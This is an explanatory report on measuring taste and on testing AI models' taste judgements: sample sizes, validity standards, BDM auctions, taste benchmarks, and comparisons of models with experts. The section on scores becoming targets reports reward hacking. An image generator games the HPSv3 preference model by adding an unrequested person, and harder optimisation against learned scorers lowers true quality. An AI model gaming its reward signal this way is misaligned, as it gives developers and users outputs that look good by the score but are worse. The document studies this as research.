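The same team's *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging* (2026) adds that fewer than 25 people can be enough to detect the strongest effects of a very specific task. The two papers differ on whether studies of brain activity or studies of connections between brain areas need the larger sample, so the figures in the bottom row are rough.

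The whole-brain figures are encouraging for small laboratories, but a pattern can be strong enough to detect and still too weak to predict one person's preferences. For psychological traits, the combined effect was about 0.66 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3. That would explain about a tenth of the variation between people, which is too little to infer Ana's taste from her scan.

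Averaging responses to the same items is the other way to manage with fewer people, which explains how Genevsky and colleagues could suggest scanning only 20 to 25. If two people's responses in the nucleus accumbens correlate at only 0.025, as the crowdfunding data implied, the Spearman–Brown formula again applies and gives an average of 25 people a reliability of 0.39. The correlation of that average with sales would be about 62% of a noise-free average's. Raising that to 90% would take about 170 people, and the forecast would still be based on only 36 projects.

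A few people can also be enough if each provides a lot of data. To predict brain responses to language, Kolling and colleagues used scans of seven people who had each listened to ten stories lasting 10 to 15 minutes. They trained on nine stories and tested on the tenth. Such a study can show that a method works for those seven people, and a researcher could model Ana's responses to music in the same way using only her data, but neither study would show how common those responses are.

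### Rough minimums for each purpose

The designs below are starting points. A pilot study that estimates reliability for the actual question is a better guide than any of them.

| Purpose | Rough minimum | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the public's average opinion of each item, with a noise ceiling of 0.9 | 7–27 people per item, depending on how much they agree | Parkinson and colleagues; Kolling and colleagues |
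| Show that one model's average error is smaller than another's | 1,000 items with at least 25 ratings each | *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* |
| Rank 50 items from comparisons | About 600 pairs, and perhaps more if judges are inconsistent | *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* |
| Learn one person's taste without help from others | More than 140 ratings, with some repeated | Bethi and colleagues |
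| Adapt a shared model to one person's strongest preferences | 15 well-chosen comparisons or a few dozen ordinary ones | Shenfeld and colleagues; *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* |
| Train a strong general reward model | About 290,000 carefully checked pairs | Liu and colleagues |
| Forecast which items the public will choose from brain scans | 20–25 people, and many more than 36 items | Genevsky and colleagues |
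| Link single brain areas to psychological differences between people | Thousands of people, and about 16,000 to detect half the effects | Noble and colleagues; Wu and Chang |
| Link a whole-brain pattern to those differences | Up to 100 people | Noble and colleagues |

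## How can a measure of taste be shown to be valid?

More data makes a measure of taste more precise, but it may still measure the wrong thing. To check its validity, a researcher has to compare it with some standard. Suppose a company has a model that scores songs for quality. It could use any of four standards:

| Standard | What the company would compare the scores with | What could mislead it |
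| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's own later judgement | Whether Ana still likes the song in a month | A month of hearing it may have changed her taste |
| A crowd | The average rating from 1,000 listeners | The average may describe hardly any of them |
| Experts | The verdicts of record producers | Producers may care about things that listeners don't notice |
| The market | Streams and sales | Promotion can sell a mediocre song |

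A model can do well by one standard and badly by another, so the choice of standard should depend on the purpose. A service choosing songs for Ana needs a model that predicts her own later judgement, while a record company forecasting revenue needs one that predicts sales. The jury of a composition prize has more reason to defer to experts.

### Qualified judges or personal taste

The best-known argument for relying on experts is in David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling in the observer and not a property of the object, but he argued that some people are better than others at noticing what is in the object. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a wine. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, people find an old key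 on a leather strap at the bottom, which shows that both men were right.

Hume required a good judge to have this delicacy, along with good sense, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five qualities, and he proposed the joint verdict of those who do as the standard of taste.

The argument would be circular if we could recognise good judges only by their liking for good works. Hume replied that whether someone has the five qualities is a question of fact. This is convincing for delicacy, since a researcher could add a trace of iron to some glasses of wine and see who notices. Freedom from prejudice is much harder to test, and noticing the iron doesn't show whether it spoils the wine.

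Hume also thought that nobody should try to correct some differences in taste, because they come from temperament or from the customs of an age and country. People who treat taste as personal extend that exception to most differences in taste. An expert can tell Ana that the ballad her sister used to play has a clumsy arrangement, but not that she is wrong to enjoy it.

Data can help show how far each view applies. If people's stable tastes had nothing in common, the joint verdict of experts wouldn't help predict what anyone else enjoys. But agreement wouldn't prove Hume right, since people can share a prejudice.

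### How much taste is shared

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then rated them all again a week later. Half of the women rated by their own taste. Among them, private taste made up 74–79% of repeatable taste in abstract art, but only 36–44% in faces. The higher figure in each range counts a woman's tendency to rate high or low overall as part of her taste. An earlier study by the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgements of faces.

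These proportions limit how well a crowd can stand in for one person. Even a model that knew the public's average taste perfectly would correlate at only about 0.5 with a typical woman's stable taste in abstract art, compared with about 0.8 for faces. (Each figure is the square root of the shared proportion.)

The other women rated each item as they thought people in general would. Their average ratings correlated with the first group's at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for artworks. Both groups' averages were reliable, so noise explains little of the difference between the two correlations. People apparently know which faces are popular, but have a much vaguer idea of which abstract paintings are.

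*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* cites research in which people agreed closely about faces and natural landscapes, and much less about abstract images. Its own results suggest that environment, not genes, affects how typical a person's taste in abstract images is. People also agree less about voices than about faces or landscapes. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* used recordings of 22 classical singers performing the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias.

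The proportions of shared and private taste depend on who the raters are and what they rate. Most of the 95 women were psychology students in Vienna, and they would have agreed less about a set of very similar faces. Experts have private tastes too. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists research on individual preferences in fields that include technical writing and peer review. The ratings of a panel of three experts may therefore reflect a good deal of private taste as well as the qualities Hume hoped experts would detect.

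### Four tests of a measure

Whatever standard the company chooses, its measure should give similar results when repeated. In the Vienna study, the correlation between a woman's two sets of ratings averaged 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for artworks. Repeatability is necessary, but a repeatable measure can still be invalid.

The measure should also agree with other measures of the same thing, preferably ones with different weaknesses. Two questionnaires may agree because people want to seem cultured on both. Agreement between a questionnaire and what people play in private would be more convincing. If the scores follow singers' fame more closely than they follow questionnaire answers or private listening, they probably measure fame.

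The measure should also predict real choices, where people spend their own time or money. Finally, it should work for new people and new songs. To test this without data leakage, researchers must keep both out of the training data. A model that works on new pop songs may still fail on jazz.

### Making honest answers pay

People often say they would pay more for something than they really would, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. One remedy is to ask an incentive-compatible question, one that people have most to gain by answering truthfully. A common example is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) auction, described in 1964.

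Suppose a vinyl record is worth £12 to Ana. She states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random between £0 and £20. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the record at that price. Otherwise she buys nothing. Her bid affects whether she buys but not the price, so she can't get a bargain by bidding low. If the record is worth *v* to her and she bids *b*, then

average gain = b(v − b/2) / 20

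| Ana's bid | What can go wrong | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £4 | She misses the record at prices from £4 to £12 | £2.00 |
| £8 | She misses it at prices from £8 to £12 | £3.20 |
| £12 | Nothing | £3.60 |
| £16 | She may pay up to £16 for it | £3.20 |
| £20 | She may pay up to £20 for it | £2.00 |

Ana does best to bid truthfully, but a bid that is £4 too high or too low costs her only 40p on average. She might also misunderstand the rules and bid low out of habit, as if she were haggling. In *Dataset and protocols on the applicability of the BDM mechanism*, Lichters, Wackershauser and colleagues (2019) had 107 consumers bid for eight real products, with an option to resell, so that researchers could test whether people bid truthfully. They describe that question as under-researched for real consumer goods.

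Without real stakes, people overstate what they would pay by an average of 21%, according to a meta-analysis of 77 studies (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*). At that rate, someone who says £12 would pay about £9.90. The bias was greater for expensive and specialist products, so it can distort the ranking of products as well as their prices. Another meta-analysis, cited in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, found a median overstatement of 39%.

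Researchers disagree about whether asking people to choose between products helps measure what they would pay. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that choices generally reduce the bias. But according to Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which usually infer a price from such choices, overstated what people would pay by 10 percentage points more than asking them directly. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people's choices were more coherent than the values they stated, but coherent choices can still exaggerate how much people would pay.

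In some studies, answers with real stakes have predicted market behaviour better, which is a good reason to use them. But they don't measure enjoyment, because Ana's bid depends on how much money she has, and she may want the record as a present for her sister.

### What recent benchmarks use as a standard

Three benchmarks from late 2026 test the taste of AI models, each against a different standard. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced TasteBench for craft, which tests whether models can tell good work from bad. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated designs with award winners. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree with one another about K-pop.

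| | What they compared | Standard | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 250 pairs of visual, brand, book and technology items | The majority of three experts | Shuffled order within each pair |
| Chen and colleagues | Designs by six AI models and by award winners, for 403 briefs | Scores from one AI judge | Hidden award status, model names and filenames |
| Wang and colleagues | 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 girl groups | Agreement between AI models | Both orders, five repeats of each, no titles or view counts |

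Wu and colleagues told their experts to judge craft, coherence and fit to the brief, and to ignore popularity. They allow clicks and shares in training data but never in the answer key, because outrage and promotion also attract clicks. The rule is sensible, but they tested no engagement data, so their results don't show how often popularity and quality diverge.

They also looked for ways to score well without any taste, and found two. The better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so always picking the first item would score 95.6%. A program that looked for telltale words in filenames scored 91.2%. Shuffling the order within each pair solves the first problem. On a subset of 107 pairs, it cut the score for always picking the first item from 91.6% to 49.5%.

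Shuffling can't make easy pairs harder, though. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, and five AI models got every book, brand and technology pair right even after shuffling. Wu and colleagues rightly treat those categories as unmeasured. Their rule that at least 60% of the experts must agree doesn't exclude any pairs, because when three people choose between two options, at least two always agree. With a larger panel the rule could exclude pairs, but it would remove the contested ones, where taste differs most. In the Vienna study, two women's ratings of abstract art correlated at only about 0.2.

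The problem with DesignTaste is its judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote the briefs from the award-winning works and then scored every image on originality, visual organisation and three other qualities. Only one image generator, ArtArk, beat the award winners on average, by 1.4 points out of 100 for posters and 0.4 for other kinds of design. For the other kinds, it won 148 comparisons and lost 141, almost an even split. All six generators scored below the award winners for originality, which counted for 30% of the total. ArtArk would have fallen behind the award winners if originality had counted for more than 43% for posters or 36% for other designs.

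The judge gave 67 points to an award-winning poster for a mass swim in Vienna, and 82.5 to ArtArk's version. Either ArtArk's poster is better or the judge's scores don't reflect the award jury's taste, and Chen and colleagues had no human raters to determine which. The judge also received only one image of each winning work, which sometimes showed only a detail. A simple check would be whether it scores award winners above entries that lost. The benchmark's code is in an online account called ArtArk-AI, which suggests a link between the benchmark and ArtArk, the top-scoring generator.

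Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for music videos, which 28 versions of AI models watched without sound, and from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs, which six versions heard. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because six random rankings would produce an average *W* of 0.17 and 28 would produce 0.04. With *m* models, the average correlation between two of them is

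r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives 0.45 to 0.76 for videos and −0.04 to 0.31 for songs, so models do agree more about videos.

Agreement between models is closer to repeatability than to validity. Many of the 28 versions were different sizes or settings of the same few models, and all of them may have learned to favour expensive-looking sets. The rankings of videos correlated with YouTube views a week after release at 0.66 for the group aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, but only the aespa result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models may also have recognised famous videos, even without titles or view counts. Asking fans to compare the same videos would show whether the models' rankings match people's preferences.

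### When a score becomes a target

The tests so far use songs, designs and answers that people or models produced without regard to the score. But developers also use scores to select outputs with Best-of-N or train models with RLHF, and a measure that predicts existing preferences well can fail badly when used this way.

We can think of a score as true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates is probably good, but probably also overrated. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is real and half is error. The winner's score would be too high, but choosing from more candidates would still improve quality. It would lower quality only if the largest errors were so large that selection favoured them over real quality, as when a few unusual outputs exploit a flaw in the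 scoring.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as an image generator's scores rising while people judge its images to be worse. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes an example from a generator after 500 steps of training against HPSv3, a model of people's preferences for images. When the prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person nobody had requested and still got a high score. Models like HPSv3 often give too much weight to bright lighting, sharp detail and human subjects.

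Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of chatbot answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then let the smaller models select answers and had the gold model score the selections. For Best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed

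R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the chatbot normally writes. The value of α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how quickly the errors catch up. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, the formula gives:

| Candidates *N* | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
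| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also held for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot worked no better than stopping training early.

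They found no neat rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and an optimisation budget *K*, which is a limit on *d*<sup>2</sup>, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

A developer should therefore increase *K* only as fast as the logarithm of *M*. In this simple form, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by 40%. The predicted dependence on *M* closely fitted experiments over that range, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. But Aouad and colleagues also used a gold reward model, so their rule still has to be tested with people.

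### Accurate scores, closed drawers

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, could measure true quality directly because they used simulated robots whose tasks had a known goal. One of the researchers watched 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm trying to open a drawer and judged which attempt in each pair was better. When he gave an answer, he was right 97.6% of the time. They trained a scorer on these judgements, and the robot then searched for plans that the scorer rated highly. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but never with harder search. Across several tasks, harder search cut true performance by up to 76%, while the scorers still correctly predicted 75–97% of held-out labels.

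A mathematical bound helps to explain this. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ across the plans under consideration, picking the best of *N* plans guarantees a true gain of only

predicted gain − σ√(N − 1)

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest-scoring of 16 plans will typically score about 1.8 above average, so its true gain is at least 0.6. The highest-scoring of 256 will score about 2.8 above average, but in the worst case it is truly 2 points worse than an average plan. The worst case may be rare, but the bound depends on errors among the plans that the search proposes, and accuracy on old clips doesn't measure those errors.

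Bakshi and Bose's safest remedy was to estimate σ from 100 ranked pairs of the search's own proposals, then limit the search accordingly. This prevented disastrous results on the drawer task and one other, but the robot still performed only 86–94% as well as it did without any search.

Accuracy on standard tests can mislead chatbot developers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and how much they improved a chatbot in training. Accuracy on examples from the chatbot's own training prompts predicted that improvement better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked its scores against the results of Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and reports a much closer match than other benchmarks achieve. More benchmark developers should check their scores against such results.

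### Validating a measure for optimisation

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model has to be reliable for the outputs that optimisation will favour. A validation study therefore has to produce those outputs and show them to people. The company with the song model could generate songs in batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256 and keep the highest-scoring song from each batch. At each batch size, listeners would choose between a selected song and a random one from the same generator, without knowing which was which. If the selected songs' win rate stops rising while their scores keep climbing, the company has found the point beyond which selecting for higher scores no longer produces songs that listeners prefer more often. It would have to repeat the test after changing either the generator or the scoring model.

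Such a study is affordable. The company needs about 780 independent comparisons at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting that listeners prefer the selected songs 55% of the time.

The listeners should not be the people whose choices trained the model. Bakshi and Bose warn that their remedy can't detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person who checks it, and listeners who once chose recordings because they were loud would probably approve of them again. A different kind of measure could expose this bias, such as bids in a BDM auction or whether people still play the song a month later. Some listeners should also judge whole playlists, because a song that wins every comparison may become tiresome among others that sound like it.

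## Can a model judge better than skilled people?

A company whose song model passed tests like these might wonder whether it still needs record producers to pick songs. Researchers have already reported models that beat people at judging smells, music and pictures. But beating people can mean three different things:

- The model predicts a group's verdict better than one member of the group does.
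- The model predicts later success, such as sales or citations, better than experts do.
- The model has better taste, so skilled people who looked closely at its disagreements with them would usually come round to its view.

Most of the reported victories are over one member of a group, and a model can win that contest with very little insight.

### Why one person is easy to beat

Suppose 70% of listeners prefer song A to song B. Two random listeners both prefer A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both prefer B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always picks A matches a random listener's choice 70% of the time. It therefore predicts a listener's choice better than another listener's choice does, using only which song is more popular.

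| Share who prefer the popular song | How often two random people agree | How often a model that picks the popular song agrees with a random person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

The model can also make some mistakes and still agree with a listener more often than not. If it identifies the more popular song in only three comparisons out of four, and 70% of people prefer that song each time, it agrees with a randomly chosen listener 60% of the time.

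Some tests count the majority's verdict as the right answer, so a perfect model scores 100% while the average listener scores 70%. The comparison is also unfair because listeners report what they like, while developers train the model to predict what other people like. A fairer test would ask people to predict this too. The women in the Vienna study who guessed other people's tastes in faces got the average ranking almost exactly right as a group.

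### Formulas against experts

Predicting later success is a harder test, and formulas have a long record of doing well at it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would get good grades. Each study compared experts' judgement of the evidence with a simple formula that used similar evidence. The formula nearly always did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, with experts clearly better in only a few.

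A model can judge better than skilled people partly because a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same evidence. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinical psychologists. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they left out the psychologists' lapses.

Expert tasters have lapses too. The winemaker Robert Hodgson tested judges at the California State Fair wine competition from 2005 to 2008. Each panel tasted 30 wines, three of which were secretly poured from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten kept those three within a single medal group, and another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Hodgson later looked at about 2,440 wines that had each been entered in more than three American competitions. About 47% had won gold at least once, but 84% of those had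 won nothing at another competition.

A formula fitted to such judges would remove their inconsistency but keep any prejudice they share. Meehl also pointed out that experts can use a fact the formula omits. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he usually does, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction.

### Smells and plant-based foods

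In 2023 Brian Lee and colleagues published a "principal odour map" in the journal *Science*. They trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules with known smells, and it learned to place molecules that smell alike close together. The network then predicted the smells of 400 new molecules from their structure. A panel of 15 people, trained with reference samples, smelled the same molecules and rated how well each of 55 words described them. For 53% of the molecules, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panelist's was.

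The network therefore performed about as well as the median panelist. This is impressive for a system that can't smell, but the result concerns what molecules smell like, not whether people like them.

*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar contest for food. The benchmark covers 215 plant-based versions of meat and dairy products in 24 categories, with more than 21,000 consumer evaluations. Given two products from the same category, a model has to predict which one the panel rated as more similar to the animal product. The model can use ingredient lists, nutrition facts and photographs.

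The best system, which combined a Bradley–Terry model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as the median panelist. On pairs that panelists had rated, it was right 66.1% of the time (confidence interval 60.4% to 71.6%), compared with 65.0% for the median panelist. Its accuracy on all 935 pairs was 68.3%, but this isn't directly comparable with the panelists' figure because each panelist tasted only some of the products in a category. Thomas and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling at about 82.5%, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

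More knowledge of chemistry did not help. Three ways of representing the molecules in each food classified the taste of single molecules with 84% to 90% accuracy, but on whole foods all three were about as accurate as each other. Texture and aroma probably matter a great deal, and ingredient lists and photographs show little of either.

The panelists were untrained, and the benchmark has no scores from food scientists. Even so, a model that performs about as well as two panelists together could help a company decide which recipes to test properly. Many small companies rely on the opinions of three to five untrained employees, while a formal tasting costs from $2,100 for 20 people at a university to $85,000 for an outsourced consumer test. The model shouldn't make the final decision, since it identified the best product in only 29% of categories, compared with 12% for guessing.

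### Music

Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had 31 annotators, whom they describe as experts, compare 4,027 pairs of AI-generated pieces of music. They trained a reward model first on labels from another AI model, then on most of these comparisons. On 500 held-out pairs, it predicted which piece the annotator had found more musical 78.2% of the time, compared with 65.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. When three annotators judged the same pairs again, they agreed with the original choices 75.2% of the time.

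The reward model's lead over people is 15 pairs, which could be chance. Even a real lead could come entirely from predicting which option most people prefer. If two annotators agree on 75.2% of pairs, a model that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a randomly chosen annotator between 75.2% and 85.5% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread across pairs. The reward model's score of 78.2% falls within that range.

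The reward model's lead over other models also depended on the test. On 1,340 comparisons from Music Arena, a public website where people compare music generators, it scored 73.4% and an older model scored 73.9%. Ma and colleagues then used their model for Best-of-N selection, keeping the clip it rated highest out of 3 or 10 generated clips. Selection improved the music, but listeners still preferred real recordings, and choosing from 10 clips was not consistently better than choosing from 3.

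### Pictures and graphic design

In 2023 Yuval Kirstain and colleagues described their image-scoring model, PickScore, as superhuman at predicting people's preferences. They had trained it on more than 500,000 choices by users of a website that generated pictures from written prompts. On 500 held-out choices, PickScore was right 70.5% of the time and people trying to predict the same choices were right 68.0% of the time, a difference of about 12 choices. Those people also did not know what each user had hoped to see when writing the prompt.

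PickScore did much worse with professional designers. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) built a design dataset by having ten designers, in two groups of five, compare posters, logos, presentations and other designs made by four image generators. The designers judged them on nine criteria, including colour harmony, typography and overall preference. PickScore agreed with the majority of five designers on 52.2% of pairs. HPSv2.1, the best of nine existing systems, agreed on 54.3%. It had been trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI images.

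Six of the nine were general models that can read both text and images, and their choices also often depended on the order of the two designs. When the researchers swapped the order, these models picked the same position, and so the other design, on 44% to 87% of pairs. None of the six had more than about 33 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on the designers' own judgements, and its best version reached 61.1%. They describe this as well short of a single designer, whom they put at 74.1%. But their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority that the designer has to match. By that formula, five people choosing at random would each score about 69%. The published splits allow a fairer calculation, which compares each designer with the other four:

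| How the five designers split | Share of pairs | One designer against all five | One designer against the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74% | 60% |

The difference comes from the close splits. Removing one of the three designers on the winning side leaves the other four tied, which counts as half. Removing one of the two on the losing side leaves the others three to one against that designer. On average, a designer agrees with the other four about 60% of the time.

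The existing systems were therefore worse than one designer, but the small trained model was about as good as one. It was right on 65% of the pairs where all five designers agreed and 60% of those where they split three to two. Because it did little better on the clearer cases, it still seems to miss much of what designers notice.

### Research ideas

Expertise should matter more for research ideas, since judging them requires specialist knowledge that takes years to acquire. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that people would match the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude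 Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model barely beat guessing. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had put in enough effort. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both scores, so the 17-point gap may not last.

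Models score far higher when the standard is citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one cited significantly more than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%.

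Tong and colleagues compared their model only with other models, so these results can't show that it beats experts. GPT-5.4 may also have learned from its ordinary training data which papers became famous. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after the period its training pairs covered. This is better evidence that it can predict success, but those papers had had little time to collect citations, so the test mostly measured early attention.

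*TastyBench*, by contrast, found that models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers gain citations. Tong and colleagues used only pairs of papers with a large gap in citations, which may have made their test easier.

Choosing between finished papers is also easier than thinking of a good project. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with the papers that people in those fields published in 2026. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of the human level for matching the papers' citations and 18% for matching their ideas.

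The human level is itself low, because researchers pursue many different projects. For instance, when Zhong and colleagues matched the ideas in the 2026 papers on machine learning systems against one another, the papers scored 13.6%. The agents often found the right problems but rarely the approaches researchers took. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger ones could do better.

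Models are also weak at spotting flaws in method. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 real research proposals to see whether models could judge a method before anyone spent time and computing power on it. According to Zhong and colleagues, the models rated unsound ideas as sound.

Researchers also disagree with each other. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to make 15 comparisons each between pairs of research directions. Some made different choices from the same pair, typically when each direction was better on a different criterion, such as novelty. When two researchers disagree about a pair, a model with a single ranking of ideas must disagree with one of them, however good its judgements are.

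### Burgers and beer

A model can also demonstrate taste by helping to make something people enjoy. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com. The model learned only from ingredients and their quantities, not from taste ratings. The researchers assumed that popular combinations of ingredients taste good, so they generated a million recipes, removed those too close to existing ones and kept the recipe that came up most often. They did this twice, with a stricter novelty rule the second time.

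At a restaurant in San Francisco, 101 people tasted five of the model's burgers and a Big Mac without knowing which was which. They rated the more novel of the two "delicious" burgers 5.7 out of 7 overall and the Big Mac 5.3. Both beat the Big Mac on flavour, 5.8 to 5.4, but not on texture. A mushroom burger with less than a tenth of the Big Mac's environmental impact scored 4.8, and a bean burger designed for nutrition scored 3.8. In a follow-up on plant-based burgers, *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (2026), a mushroom burger's average rating was similar to the Big Mac's.

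The evidence that the "delicious" burgers taste better is fairly weak. The published averages imply *p* values of about 0.04, and Tac and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made. Their test also ignored that the same people rated every burger, and accounting for this might have strengthened the evidence. Some of the difference may be due to the cooking, because the model supplied only ingredients and quantities. An executive chef worked out how to cook the burgers and other chefs made them, while the researchers bought the Big Macs. The researchers would have to include burgers designed by a chef to find out whether the model designs better ones.

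In *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024) measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers, had a trained panel of 16 people taste them, and collected 180,000 reviews from the website RateBeer. On beers held out of training, their best model explained 67% of the variation in RateBeer scores from the chemistry alone. The panel's liking for a beer correlated at only 0.29 with its RateBeer score, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation.

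Chemical analysis predicted the public's ratings far better than skilled tasters' enjoyment did. But the tasters weren't trying to predict those ratings, and they tasted blind. RateBeer's reviewers usually knew what they were drinking, and they favoured expensive beers and speciality styles over lagers and alcohol-free beers. The chemical data contain much of this information, since alcohol content and acidity indicate a beer's style. Telling the model each beer's style did not improve its predictions, which suggests that it could already infer the style.

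The next experiment is better evidence that the model had learned something about flavour. Schreurs and colleagues took a blond beer and added a mixture of compounds that the model linked to high scores, such as ethyl acetate and lactic acid. Trained tasters preferred the altered beer in blind tests, so prices and reputations can't explain the preference. They still preferred it when the mixture contained no extra alcohol, and a similar mixture improved an alcohol-free beer. Each test had only 13 or 20 tasters, and at least 11 of the 13 or 15 of the 20 had to choose the altered beer for the result to be statistically significant. But the original beers were not well liked, and a good brewer might have improved them too.

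### Fame, skill and new styles

Citations and sales are imperfect standards, because a fashionable topic or a large marketing budget raises both. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence followed up papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations. Either the reviewers were poor judges, or citations measure something other than quality.

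Tong and colleagues reply that citations reflect a research community's verdict over many years. They also found that their model's judgement carried over to other measures of a community's response. This makes it less likely that the model learned a quirk of citation counts, but those other measures may also favour fashionable work. A publisher or record company needs to predict fashion as part of forecasting demand, but a model trained on citations could do harm if a funder used it to look for neglected ideas.

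Many of the people in these comparisons were not skilled judges. The food panelists were ordinary consumers, which makes them the right standard for a consumer product but a weak test of whether a model can judge better than skilled people. Models that had not trained on the experts' own judgements did much worse against professional designers and safety researchers. A small model matched a single designer after training on the designers' judgements, so a lack of relevant data probably explains some of the gap.

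Unfamiliar styles are a more serious problem, because a model learns from past judgements. The image scorers trained mostly on photograph-like pictures worked badly on graphic design. The beer model also failed to learn that a compound can become unpleasant in large amounts. Too much ethyl acetate makes beer smell of nail polish, but the model predicted that adding more beyond a certain level would not change how much drinkers liked the beer. Commercial breweries rarely sell beer with that much ethyl acetate, so the training data had no examples.

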